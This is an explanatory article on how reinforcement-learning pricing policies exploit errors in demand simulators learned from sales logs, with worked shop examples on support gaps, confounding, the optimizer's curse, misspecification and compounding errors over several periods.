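# How reinforcement-learning pricing policies exploit errors in learned demand simulators

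## What is a learned demand simulator, and what does it mean for a policy to exploit it?

Dynamic pricing is the practice of changing a product's price over time as demand, stock and the season change. A firm could let pricing software try prices on real customers, but bad prices lose revenue for as long as the trial runs. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Bian, Wang and Qi, 2024) observes that firms often have to rely on historical sales records instead. A firm can use these records to build a learned demand simulator, a program that predicts sales from an estimated relation between price and demand and updates stock and other conditions accordingly. A pricing algorithm can then test prices in the simulator without losing revenue.

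The algorithm maximises revenue in the simulator, which is only an estimate of real demand. If the simulator overpredicts demand at some price, that price looks more profitable than it is, and the algorithm tends to settle there. Researchers call this model exploitation, meaning a gain in a learned model that comes from the model's errors and is absent or reversed in reality.

### From sales records to a pricing policy

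The process starts with logged data, which record past prices, the circumstances in which the firm charged them, and the sales that followed. The rule that set those prices, whether a manager's habit or older software, is the behaviour policy. An analyst uses the log to fit a response curve, which gives expected demand as a function of price with other circumstances held fixed. The simulator uses this curve to predict sales at a given price, usually with some random noise, then subtracts those sales from stock and advances the date. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a decision rule by trial and error, then runs many simulated seasons and shifts its pricing rule towards the prices that earned more.

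Santha Kumari Amma (2025), in *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing*, followed this whole sequence using a dataset of retail transactions from 2011. The study fitted a separate demand model to each of 60 products, using boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before). On the last nineteen days of data, which were held out from fitting, the models reached an R² of 0.82 on the logarithm of sales, meaning they accounted for about four fifths of its variation. The policy set each price by choosing from a bounded list of multipliers on a reference price, and the study compared its finished policies using profits calculated from the fitted models. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) uses much the same method for 50 products, with a validation R² of 0.65. Neither R² measures how well the models predict sales at prices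 the retailer never charged, because the validation sales also happened at the retailer's own prices.

Reinforcement learning describes a task like this with four terms. The state is the current situation, the action is the choice made, the reward is the immediate payoff, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Bian and colleagues describe a shop with limited stock in these terms. The state is the number of units left, *x*, and the action is the price, *a*. If *D* customers want to buy, the reward is *a* × min(*D*, *x*), because the shop cannot sell more units than it has, and the next state is *x* − min(*D*, *x*).

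Suppose such a shop has 150 units to sell over two weeks, and 90 customers a week want one at a price of 12. In the first week it earns 1,080 and has 60 units left. In the second week it sells those units for 720 and turns 30 customers away. If it had opened at a price of 8 and sold 110 units, it would have earned 880 and had only 40 units left, worth 480 at a price of 12. The policy therefore has to maximise total revenue over the season, and a simulator has to predict the remaining stock accurately as well as the sales.

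### A shop with three prices in its log

The failure can also occur in a simpler setting, such as an invented shop that restocks fully every week. One week's price has no effect on the next week, so a policy is a single price. Unit cost is zero, so revenue equals profit. The shop has rotated three prices, 8, 10 and 12, on a fixed schedule, and mean weekly sales at those prices were 110, 100 and 90 units. Its pricing system accepts any price up to 40.

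The three averages lie exactly on a straight line, 150 − 5*p*, where *p* is the price. An analyst who fits that line and builds a simulator on it has made no visible mistake. True demand, which the firm does not know, follows the same line up to a price of 14. Above 14, it falls by 20 units for each unit increase in price and reaches zero at 18, as might happen if a competitor sold a very similar product for about 14.

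| Price | Sales, fitted line | Sales, true | Revenue, fitted line | Revenue, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 110 | 110 | 880 | 880 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 90 | 90 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 14 | 80 | 80 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 15 | 75 | 60 | 1,125 | 900 |
| 16 | 70 | 40 | 1,120 | 640 |
| 18 | 60 | 0 | 1,080 | 0 |

Simulated revenue is *p*(150 − 5*p*), or 150*p* − 5*p*². Its slope, 150 − 10*p*, is zero at a price of 15, so a policy that trains well in this simulator ends up at 15, with a predicted revenue of 1,125 a week. The shop would actually earn 900 at that price. The predicted revenue is 45 a week more than the shop already earned at 12, but the shop would lose 180 a week by making the change. The best price under true demand is 14, which brings in 1,120 a week, so the policy's regret, the difference in revenue between its choice and the best available one, is 220 a week.

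The line is exactly right at every price up to 14, well past the last price in the log, so extrapolation did no harm up to that point. The policy chose 15, where the line is wrong, because the simulator predicted only 5 a week more than at 14, and an optimiser takes the highest value however small the margin. Any method that finds the maximum of the same curve would choose 15, so the mistake is not specific to reinforcement learning. A different extrapolation rule (what a fitted model predicts outside its data) could have led the policy to a different price.

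### Missing prices and misleading prices

The problem at a price of 15 is a lack of support. Support is the set of combinations of circumstance and price that the behaviour policy could have produced. Looking at prices alone can hide gaps in the data. Suppose the shop had charged 12 only in summer and 8 only in winter. The log would contain many weeks at each price, but no winter week at 12. A model that assumes the season shifts sales by the same amount at every price would still make a confident prediction for a winter week at 12.

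Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from a fixed dataset, therefore consider support separately for each state. One measure they describe is the total probability that the new policy gives, in a given state, to actions whose probability under the behaviour policy was below some small threshold. For the seasonal shop, a policy that always charges 12 scores zero in summer and one in winter.

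Coverage is the degree to which the logged data represent the prices that a new policy would charge. A price that the shop tried for one week in five years has support but very poor coverage.

Such gaps are normal in pricing. Bian and colleagues point out that firms usually charge a limited set of prices for operational or business reasons, without deliberately exploring the range, and that the best price may be missing from the log, as it is here. Limiting the shop to its three logged prices would protect it from the mistake of charging 15, but would also cost it 40 a week, the difference between 1,080 at 12 and 1,120 at 14. The shop cannot tell from its log whether 14 or 15 is the better price.

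Confounding is a different defect, and it can make the curve wrong even at prices the firm has charged hundreds of times. It arises when something the log does not record affects both price and sales. Suppose half the weeks in the shop's history were quiet, with demand of 130 − 5*p*, and half were busy, with demand of 170 − 5*p*. Average demand is still 150 − 5*p* over the prices in use. The manager senses which kind of week is coming and charges 8 in quiet weeks and 12 in busy ones. The log then shows 90 sales at 8 and 110 sales at 12, so the fitted line is 50 + 5*p*, and demand appears to rise with price. A policy trained on this line would charge the system's limit of 40, where the simulator predicts 250 sales and revenue of 10,000.

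Ten more years of the same log would only make the estimate of the upward line more precise. If the manager had recorded which weeks were quiet, that would have removed the confounding but left a support problem, because the shop never charged 12 in a quiet week or 8 in a busy one. The two defects are therefore distinct but closely related.

There is good reason to expect confounding in real sales data. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025) warns that a retailer's promotions and store-level prices may respond to local demand, stock or competition that the retailer could see but the researchers could not. It addresses this by using wholesale costs, which are set by manufacturers' contracts and change less often than shelf prices. If wholesale costs affect purchases only through the retail price, price changes that follow costs reveal the effect of price alone.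 *BGM-IV* (2026) uses a synthetic airline benchmark with the same structure. A hidden demand shock affects both ticket price and sales, while a cost variable directly affects only the price. The experimenters set the strength of the confounding, which nobody can do with real sales data.

It is less clear how much damage confounding does in practice. In *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2016) applied a test for it to data on interest-rate setting and concluded that plain prediction can work well there, with some critical limitations.

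*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) suggests why people who build simulators may overlook the issue. Economists mostly work with observed choices and worry first about actions that correlate with unseen causes of the outcome. Reinforcement-learning researchers are used to controlling the process that generates their data, and they think of a model as "a simulator you can call". But calling a learned demand simulator, even a million times, provides no new information about customers.

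In the rest of the example, the shop keeps its fixed schedule, so its log is free of confounding. The only problem with a price of 15 is missing support, meaning the log has no data there.

### Model exploitation as a term

Researchers observed this failure before it had its current name. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) describes a simulated cart that had to move to a target without dropping a pole balanced on it. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points, which a cautious controller had collected on runs that began close to the target, and then computed the policy that would be best if the model were correct. The policy coped with a start at a distance of 12 but crashed from further out, because the best path in the model strayed far from the data. "Exploiting" in the title has a different sense, and refers to using the model's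 estimate of its own uncertainty as a source of caution.

Writers in the following years mostly used the term "model bias". Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) still used it in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, but they also described policies that "exploit regions where insufficient data is available".

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) contains the best-known demonstration. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game, entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs in the air, neither of which works in the real game. With the network's randomness turned almost off, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the network but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps that random moves lasted.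 With considerably more randomness in the network, the agent averaged 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) already used "model exploitation" as a set phrase in *When to Trust Your Model*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term's history, finds no single origin, and gives it a formal definition. Informally, a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. The shop's fitted line makes this error with the prices 15 and 12. Levine and colleagues had instead emphasized real performance that falls well below the model's prediction. The shop fits that description too, since its real result was 900 and the predicted one was 1,125.

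Model exploitation is a different problem from a badly written reward, though the two are easy to confuse. In the shop example, the reward is revenue, price times units sold, which is what the owner wants, but the simulator predicts the wrong number of units. If the owner had instead told the algorithm to maximise units sold when the aim was revenue, the policy would have chosen the lowest price available even in a perfect simulator.

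*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose learned model lets an agent pass through walls. People asked which of two routes does the task better may prefer the one through the wall because it is shorter, but they will reject it if asked which is more realistic. Feedback about the goal can therefore make exploitation worse, and the paper proposes feedback about the model as the remedy.

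Ordinary forecast error is a separate problem, because a simulator can forecast poorly and still lead the policy to the right price. Suppose a simulator had the true shape of the shop's demand but overstated sales by 20 per cent at every price. At a price of 14, it would predict revenue of 1,344 when the shop would take 1,120, but it would still lead the policy to 14. The straight line makes no error at the logged prices, yet it leads the policy to 15. The policy's choice depends on where the errors lie and whether they change how the prices rank by revenue.

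Some evidence from a more realistic setting also suggests that a model that fits demand less well can lead to better pricing decisions. *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (2026) compared two versions of a baseline pricing method, one with full information about how customers choose and one that estimated its parameters from a finite sample of choices. The estimated version fitted customers' behaviour less well but did better than the full-information version on 8 of 10 test problems.

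The usual check on a forecasting model offers little protection for the same reason. An analyst who held back a fifth of the shop's weeks and tested the line on them would find it accurate, because all those weeks had a price of 8, 10 or 12. Kurutach and colleagues made the general point about cross-validation, which repeats such a test on different portions of the data. Cross-validation can show that a model is accurate on new cases similar to those in the data, but the optimiser moves towards cases that are different.

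## Why does optimisation seek out the simulator's errors?

Suppose the simulator's errors were pure chance, as likely to be too low as too high at every price. They would roughly cancel across all prices, but the policy charges only the price with the highest estimate. That estimate may be highest because the price is good, because its error was favourable, or both, so it is too high on average. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overvalued the prize. Its other common name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats it as a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

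### The best of ten noisy estimates

Suppose ten prices would each earn exactly 1,000 a week, and an analyst estimates the revenue at each one with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 100. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. But the highest of the ten is almost always too high, because it falls below 1,000 only if all ten do, and the probability of that is one in 1,024.

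If *F*(*v*) is the probability that one estimate is below *v*, the probability that the highest of ten is below *v* is *F*(*v*)¹⁰. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a table by Smith and Winkler in which the mean of this distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The expected highest estimate is therefore about 1,154, for a price that earns 1,000. The excess would be 56 with two prices, 85 with three and 116 with five, so each additional price adds less.

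Ben-Haim also proves that the curse does not depend on equal revenues or normal errors. The chosen price's estimated revenue is at least as high as that of the truly best price, but its true revenue is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best price's estimate, which averages zero.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are far apart, because errors then rarely change which option ranks first. For three prices with true values of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and the same standard deviation of 100, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen price's value by 54 on average. These figures are from Smith and Winkler (2007), who recalculated them after finding a mistake in their original simulation, which had given an average overestimate equivalent to 22.

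Whether the errors are correlated also matters. If every estimate is too high or too low by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the top option isn't chosen because of a lucky error. The simulator that overstated sales by 20 per cent at every price was a similar case, and the policy still chose a price of 14.

A fitted curve's errors at different prices are related but not identical. Suppose the shop's weekly sales vary with a standard deviation of 20 and its log holds 50 weeks at each of the three prices. The standard error of the fitted slope is then 1, so another log from the same shop could easily have given a slope of −4 or −6 instead of −5. If average sales at a price of 10 stay at 100, a slope of −4 gives a best price of 17.50 in the simulator and predicted revenue of 1,225. A slope of −6 gives a best price of 13.33 and predicted revenue of 1,067.

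These two errors in the slope are equal and opposite, yet the two predictions average 1,146, which is more than the 1,125 from the middle line. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive this kind of bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. The real outcomes are even more uneven. The shop would earn 175 a week at 17.50 and 1,111 at 13.33, so the log with the higher prediction would lead to a far worse price.

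*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in experiments, distinguishes two measures of the curse. The first is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option, and the second is the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen option. The second exceeds the first by the regret. With ten equally good prices, both measures are 154 and the regret is zero, so the firm overestimates its revenue but loses nothing by its choice. In the shop, the estimate at a price of 15 is 225 too high, of which 5 is the excess over the best attainable revenue and 220 is regret.

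Noise alone can make a firm greatly overestimate its profit when it sets many prices at once. In *Optimization Beyond Prediction* (2016), Ito and Fujimaki simulated a retailer choosing among five prices for each of up to 50 products, using a demand model of the correct mathematical form. With 50 products and moderate noise, predicted profit was more than 15 per cent too high, although the chosen prices were close to the best. The overestimate shrank with more training data.

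Ito and Fujimaki then applied the method to 50 beers in a Tokyo supermarket, keeping each price within its own historical range. Ordinary regression predicted a profit increase of 33.2 per cent. After they subtracted a rough allowance for overestimation, based on their simulations, the same prices could have reduced profit. Nobody charged those prices, so the true result is unknown. With five prices each, 50 beers allow about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations, and 1,065 days of sales cover almost none of them. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (2025) calls this overestimation "optimistic bias" and still lists it among the field's main difficulties.

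Reinforcement learning can add its own winner's curse during training. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state and updates those estimates using the highest estimate in the next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a case with two equally good actions and finds that the higher of the two estimates is too high on average, even if both start at their true values. With only one action, the average error is zero. Unlike errors in the response curve, this overestimate shrinks if the firm runs more simulated seasons.

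### Prices with little data behind them

The ten estimates so far were equally precise. Now suppose the firm has charged nine of the prices for 100 weeks each and the tenth for only one week. Each price still earns a true average of 1,000 a week, and weekly revenue varies around that average with a standard deviation of 200. The standard deviation of an estimated average is 200 divided by the square root of the number of weeks, so it is 20 for the nine prices and 200 for the tenth.

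The tenth price is chosen about 44 per cent of the time, rather than the 10 per cent expected if all ten prices were equally likely to be chosen. The best of the nine precise estimates is usually around 1,030, and the tenth estimate exceeds that in almost every case where its error is positive. When the tenth price is chosen, its estimate averages about 1,180. Including this poorly measured price raises the expected best estimate to about 1,096, compared with 1,031 if all ten were precise.

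The tenth price can rank first even when it is worse than the others. If it truly earned only 900, it would still rank first about 26 per cent of the time, whereas a price that earned 900 and had 100 weeks of data would almost never do so. An estimate with a large error is as likely to be far too low as far too high, but when it is too low the firm ignores the price and nobody notices the mistake.

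*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proved a general version of this for choices among a fixed set of options. Even when nearly all the logged data concern the best option, picking the option with the highest average reward can have an expected loss that does not shrink as the log grows. This is because an inferior option that appears only once or twice in the log may happen to have given the maximum reward.

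A fitted line is also less reliable at prices far from the middle of the data, because any error in the slope matters more there. For the shop, the standard error of predicted sales is 3.2 times as large at a price of 15 as at 10, and about 18 times as large at 40. This calculation treats the true response curve as a straight line, so it leaves out the error that ruined the shop's choice.

### Errors that more data do not remove

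More data reduce noise. With four times as many weeks at each of the ten equally measured prices, the standard deviation would halve to 50 and the expected overestimate would fall from 154 to 77. A systematic error, however, has the same direction each time the analyst collects similar data and refits the model. The shop's overprediction at a price of 15 is systematic, so more weeks of data at 8, 10 and 12 would not correct it.

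Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. As data accumulate, the standard fitting method settles on the member of the model family closest to the truth, by a measure that depends on the data collected. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) study the regret that remains and find that choosing parameters for the quality of the resulting decision, rather than the fit to the data, helps when the misspecification is substantial.

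The method requires knowing what each possible decision would have cost on each past day. A shop can work that out from recorded demand when it is deciding how much stock to order, but not when it is setting a price, because demand depends on the price it charged.

Misspecification is common in pricing, and sometimes deliberate. *Loss Functions for Discrete Contextual Pricing with Observational Data* (2021) notes that a seller may choose a simple family of demand models because it is easy to interpret and optimise. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) examines models that are only slightly wrong and identifies kinds of misspecification that do not affect the decision. But a firm would have to know how its model is wrong to tell whether its misspecification is one of these kinds.

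*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) precisely distinguishes noise from systematic error. A policy's predicted value equals its true value plus the model's average error over the policy's choices. If the errors are pure noise, sample splitting removes the bias towards overestimating the chosen policy's value. The firm chooses the policy using one part of the log, then evaluates it with a new model fitted to another part. The new model's errors did not influence the choice of policy, so they don't systematically inflate its predicted value. If both models make the same systematic error, the second repeats the first's overestimate.

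The paper uses two constructions to test several assurances that researchers offer for such predictions. Researchers may point out that the model is accurate on held-out data, that its results are stable when they refit it, that the historical choices were random, that the model family contains the truth, or that they split the sample.

### A line fitted to a peak

In the first example, a decision-maker picks a number *t* between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at *t* = 0 to a peak of 1,000 at *t* = 0.9, then falls linearly back to 0 at *t* = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data in which *t* was chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line through the origin, *βt*.

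Least squares sets *β* to the average of *t* times the outcome, divided by the average of *t*². The first average is 316.7 and the second is one third, so *β* is 950. The line always rises, so it is highest at *t* = 1, where it predicts 950 but the true outcome is 0. The regret from choosing *t* = 1 is the full 1,000. A manager would have no reason to find the prediction suspicious, because 950 is less than the best achievable outcome.

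The line is too high only when *t* is above about 0.913, less than 9 per cent of the range, and is exact or too low everywhere else. Its mean squared error is 32,500, and about four fifths of that comes from the last tenth of the range.

A mean squared error of 32,500 corresponds to a typical error of 180 on outcomes between 0 and 1,000, and to an R² of 0.61, so this version of the model is only moderately accurate. The argument becomes stronger as the peak moves closer to 1. With the peak at 0.99, the mean squared error is 3,325 and R² is 0.96, but the line predicts 995 at *t* = 1, where the true value is still 0. Bastani and colleagues prove that the error can be made arbitrarily small in this way, so no threshold for average accuracy can rule out the failure.

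The other assurances fail for simpler reasons. With unlimited data, every refit gives the same line, so the result is stable. Two halves of a split sample also give the same line, so the evaluation model reproduces the 950. Random historical choices prevent confounding, but a straight line still cannot fit a curved relationship. The only assurance missing from this example is a model family that contains the true relationship.

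An analyst could still find this mistake by plotting predictions against outcomes. When the peak is at 0.9, the highest tenth of the predictions average about 903, while the corresponding outcomes average 500. When the peak is at 0.99, the two averages are 945 and 909, so the mistake is much easier to miss. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden collapse may be unlikely in practice, but they argue that real problems have many more variables than this example's single number between 0 and 1, which leaves more room for small, badly fitted regions.

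This construction has data everywhere, so it shows that model exploitation does not require a gap in the data. A small region where the model overestimates the reward is enough. A region with no data is the extreme case. If the historical values of *t* had all been below 0.9, the line would have fitted the data with a mean squared error of zero and predicted 1,111 at *t* = 1. Removing the informative data would have improved the measured accuracy while making the overestimate at *t* = 1 larger. The shop is in this position, since its line fits exactly at all three logged prices.

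### One effect shared between two features

Flexible models need regularisation, a restraint that stops them from fitting noise. The second construction shows that regularisation can itself cause a systematic error, so a more flexible model may not solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues present the construction with two cities to which an agency could send refugees, but it works equally well with two prices.

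Suppose a shop charges nearly all its customers a standard price and charges a few, chosen at random, a rare price. Each customer has a score *x*, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Revenue from a customer, measured relative to the average, is 100*x* plus some noise at either price, so neither price raises the expected revenue from any customer.

The analyst wants to know whether different customers should get different prices, so the model contains both *x* and *tx*, where *t* is 1 for the standard price and 0 for the rare one. These two features are equal for everyone who paid the standard price, so those customers' records determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 100. Ordinary regression would have to estimate how the 100 is split from the few customers who saw the rare price, and its estimates would be erratic.

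Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The squares of the true coefficients, 100 and 0, sum to 10,000. Coefficients of 50 and 50 fit the standard-price customers equally well, but their squares sum to only 5,000. If the penalty is large enough relative to the evidence from the rare price, ridge regression therefore divides the effect almost equally between the two coefficients.

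The model still correctly predicts 100*x* at the standard price, but it now predicts 50*x* at the rare price. For a customer with a score of −1, it predicts −100 at the standard price and −50 at the rare price, so the rare price appears to be worth 50 more. For a customer with a score of 1, the rare price appears to be worth 50 less. These errors cancel across customers, but the policy gives the rare price only to customers with scores below zero, for whom the error makes that price look better. The model therefore predicts an average gain of 100 / (2√(2π)), or about 20 per customer, when the true gain is zero.

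If 1 per cent of customers saw the rare price, the mistake would add only 25 to the mean squared error, compared with a variance of 10,000 in revenue caused by the scores, so held-out accuracy would hardly change. The mistake occurs even though the historical prices were random and, this time, the model family contains the truth. The result is also stable, because ridge regression divides the effect in much the same way each time. Sample splitting fails for the same reason, since it only fits the model to separate data. Bastani and colleagues prove that, even with splitting, the false gain in this example stays above about 13, apart from a term that vanishes as the log grows.

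That proof requires the rare option to become rarer as the log grows. If the shop kept showing the rare price to a fixed share of its customers, it would eventually have enough records to separate the two features, and it could relax the penalty. The error is therefore systematic for a log of a given size, but unlike the error in the first construction, it would disappear with enough data of the same kind. It causes no regret here because the two prices are equally good, but the shop expects a gain it won't get and may spend money changing prices to obtain it.

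The same mechanism may affect the boosted trees that Santha Kumari Amma used for retail demand. Bastani and colleagues point out that boosted trees are built from shallow trees and inherit their biases. Random forests, which average many trees, also smooth their estimates where data are scarce. They think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough for a model to look accurate and stable but too little for a precise check that does not rely on the model. In their simulation of refugee placement, with 33,000 training records, models predicted gains of around 60 per cent although no placement policy could have raised employment.

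## What changes when one price affects later sales?

So far, the shop has restocked every week. When stock is limited, a simulator that overpredicts demand counts revenue that the shop will not receive and removes units that will still be on the shelf from its stock count.

Suppose the shop has 120 units to sell over two weeks, with no further deliveries and no use for leftover units. True demand in each week is the same as before, and the simulator uses the same fitted line. Sales match expected demand exactly, to keep the arithmetic simple.

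### The value of a unit kept for later

The usual way to solve such a problem is to work backwards. In the last week, the value of the remaining stock is the most revenue it can bring in that week. In any earlier week, the value of charging a price is this week's revenue plus the value of whatever stock remains. In symbols, with *x* units in stock, price *a* and demand *D*:

*Q*ₜ(*x*, *a*) = E[*a* × min(*D*, *x*) + *V*ₜ₊₁(*x* − min(*D*, *x*))]

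*V*ₜ(*x*) = the largest *Q*ₜ(*x*, *a*) over all prices *a*

Here E means the average over random demand, and *V* is zero once the season has ended. This is the Bellman equation for the stock problem. Bian and colleagues rewrite it using *F*ₜ(*d* | *a*), the probability that no more than *d* customers want to buy at price *a*:

*Q*ₜ(*x*, *a*) = *ax* − Σ *F*ₜ(*d* | *a*) × [*a* − *V*ₜ₊₁(*x* − *d*) + *V*ₜ₊₁(*x* − *d* − 1)], summed over *d* from 0 to *x* − 1

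The formula starts with the revenue from selling every unit at price *a*. For each unit that might not sell, it subtracts *a* and adds the unit's value next week. If the simulator predicts a sale that never happens, it therefore overstates the value of charging *a* by *a* minus the unit's value next week. The simulator overstates revenue but also understates leftover stock, which partly offsets the error. The offset is small when the shop has little time left to sell the leftover units.

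### One error followed through two weeks

At a price of 15, the fitted line predicts sales of 75 a week, so 120 units would not last two weeks. The best plan in the simulator is to charge 18 in both weeks and sell 60 units each week. The limited stock has moved the policy further from the logged prices of 8, 10 and 12, to a price at which nobody will buy.

| | In the simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
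| Week 1: price | 18 | 18 |
| Week 1: sales | 60 | 0 |
| Week 1: revenue | 1,080 | 0 |
| Stock carried forward | 60 | 120 |
| Week 2: price | 18 | 15 |
| Week 2: sales | 60 | 60 |
| Week 2: revenue | 1,080 | 900 |
| Total revenue | 2,160 | 900 |

The price in the second week differs because a policy sets a price for each stock level. With 120 units and one week left, the policy charges 15, sells 60 units and leaves 60 unsold. The shop would have earned 1,800, the most possible, by charging 15 in both weeks, and 1,440 by staying at 12.

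The simulator overestimated revenue by 1,260, which is the sum of its errors in the two weeks. In week 1 it counted 1,080 of revenue that the shop did not earn. It also predicted that the shop would enter week 2 with 60 units, but the shop had 120. In the simulator, a stock of 120 is worth 1,125 and a stock of 60 is worth 1,080, so the extra 60 units offset only 45 of the error and leave 1,035. In week 2 the simulator predicted revenue of 1,125 at a price of 15, but the shop took 900, which adds 225.

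Limited stock can also make a previously harmless error costly. If the shop has 120 units to sell over two weeks, the simulator that overstated sales by 20 per cent at every price predicts that 60 will sell in the first week at 15.50, but only 50 do. The policy then charges about 15.08 for the remaining 70 units, and the shop earns about 1,655 in total. That is 145 less than the best plan would earn, because the simulator overstated how fast the stock would sell.

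Errors in later values also affect earlier decisions. Bian and colleagues point out that poor information about a price in one state can distort the estimated values of other states. In the simulator, 60 units in the last week are worth 1,080, but in reality they can earn at most 900. Every earlier decision that might leave 60 units for the last week is based on the incorrect value of 1,080.

### The simulation lemma

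The breakdown of the 1,260 follows a general rule. A fixed policy's real value differs from its value in a model by the sum of the errors at each step, averaged over the situations that the policy reaches in reality. Each step's error is the error in the immediate reward plus the effect of a wrong next state on the model's estimate of future value. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for problems with a fixed number of steps.

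The simulation lemma turns the identity into a worst-case bound. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is never wrong by more than *ε*ᵣ. Let *δ* be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Over *T* steps, the model's estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by at most

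*T* *ε*ᵣ + *δ* *T*(*T* − 1)/2

The reward error can occur *T* times, which gives the first term. A wrong transition at the first step can distort all *T* − 1 rewards that follow, one at the second step can distort *T* − 2, and so on, which gives the second term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same process in practice, where each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction, so small errors compound.

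This formula overstates the damage over long periods because it adds a new misplaced share *δ* of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − *δ*)ᵗ after *t* steps. Its bound is the smallest possible under these assumptions. With both errors at 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

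| Weeks | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound as a share of the maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 13 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 6.7% |
| 52 | 13.78 | 11.70 | 22.5% |

A policy chosen in the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the best one's.

Writers disagree about whether these errors grow with the horizon or with its square, mostly because they use different units. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic, which is right if the error is measured against one week's revenue. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) calls it linear because it measures the error against the largest total a policy could earn. The last column of the table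 uses Jiang's scale.

Jiang also explains why total variation can exaggerate how much an error matters. It treats a prediction of 60 units left as completely wrong if the true number is 61, although the two stock levels are worth almost the same. Zhu and colleagues prove that a total variation error of 1 can leave the value of every policy exactly right, and that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. In the last week of the example, predicting 120 units instead of 110 would do no harm, because both are more than the shop can sell.

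Small errors matter more if the policy reacts sharply to stock. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for models without randomness, with a bound that grows with the policy's sensitivity to the state. The shop's policy charges 18 with 60 units left and 15 with 120, so an error in the stock level also leads to an error in the next price.

When the simulator overpredicts demand, the rewritten Bellman equation gives a tighter limit on the error in a policy's value than the lemma does. Extra stock never has negative value in the simulator, so each false sale inflates the policy's value by at most its price. In the two-week example, 60 false sales at a price of 18 and 15 at a price of 15 give a limit of 1,305, close to the actual error of 1,260. If a simulator overpredicted sales by one unit a week at a price of 15, the overestimate would grow by at most 15 a week,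 however long the season. But at unsupported prices, the firm does not know how many of the predicted sales are false.

### Shorter simulations

For years, researchers limited compounding errors by keeping simulated runs short. The 2022 survey reports that methods such as that of Janner and colleagues used fewer than about 10 steps for this reason. But a short run needs an estimate of the reward that would have followed, and that estimate can also be too high.

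More recently, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that longer runs can help. Its method used runs of 64 to 512 steps and cut them off where several fitted models disagreed. Across 33 benchmark datasets, it was competitive with leading methods that penalise uncertainty. Versions with short runs failed because they severely overestimated future value. Where to stop a simulation is therefore a separate choice from the period over which the policy's decisions matter. A shop with a two-week season can simulate both weeks, but if it simulates only the first, it still has to estimate the value of the unsold stock.

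### When two models rank policies differently

The simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's predicted value, but a firm choosing between policies may care more about their ranking. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows that the error in the predicted difference between two policies' values depends on the difference between the model's errors for the two policies. An error that is the same for every policy therefore does not change their ranking.

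*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a paper from May 2026, builds its definition of exploitability on ranking. Let *J*(*π*) be the real value of policy *π* and *Ĵ*(*π*) its value in the model. The pair formed by the model and reality is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, *π* and *π*′, such that

*J*(*π*) > *J*(*π*′) and *Ĵ*(*π*′) > *Ĵ*(*π*)

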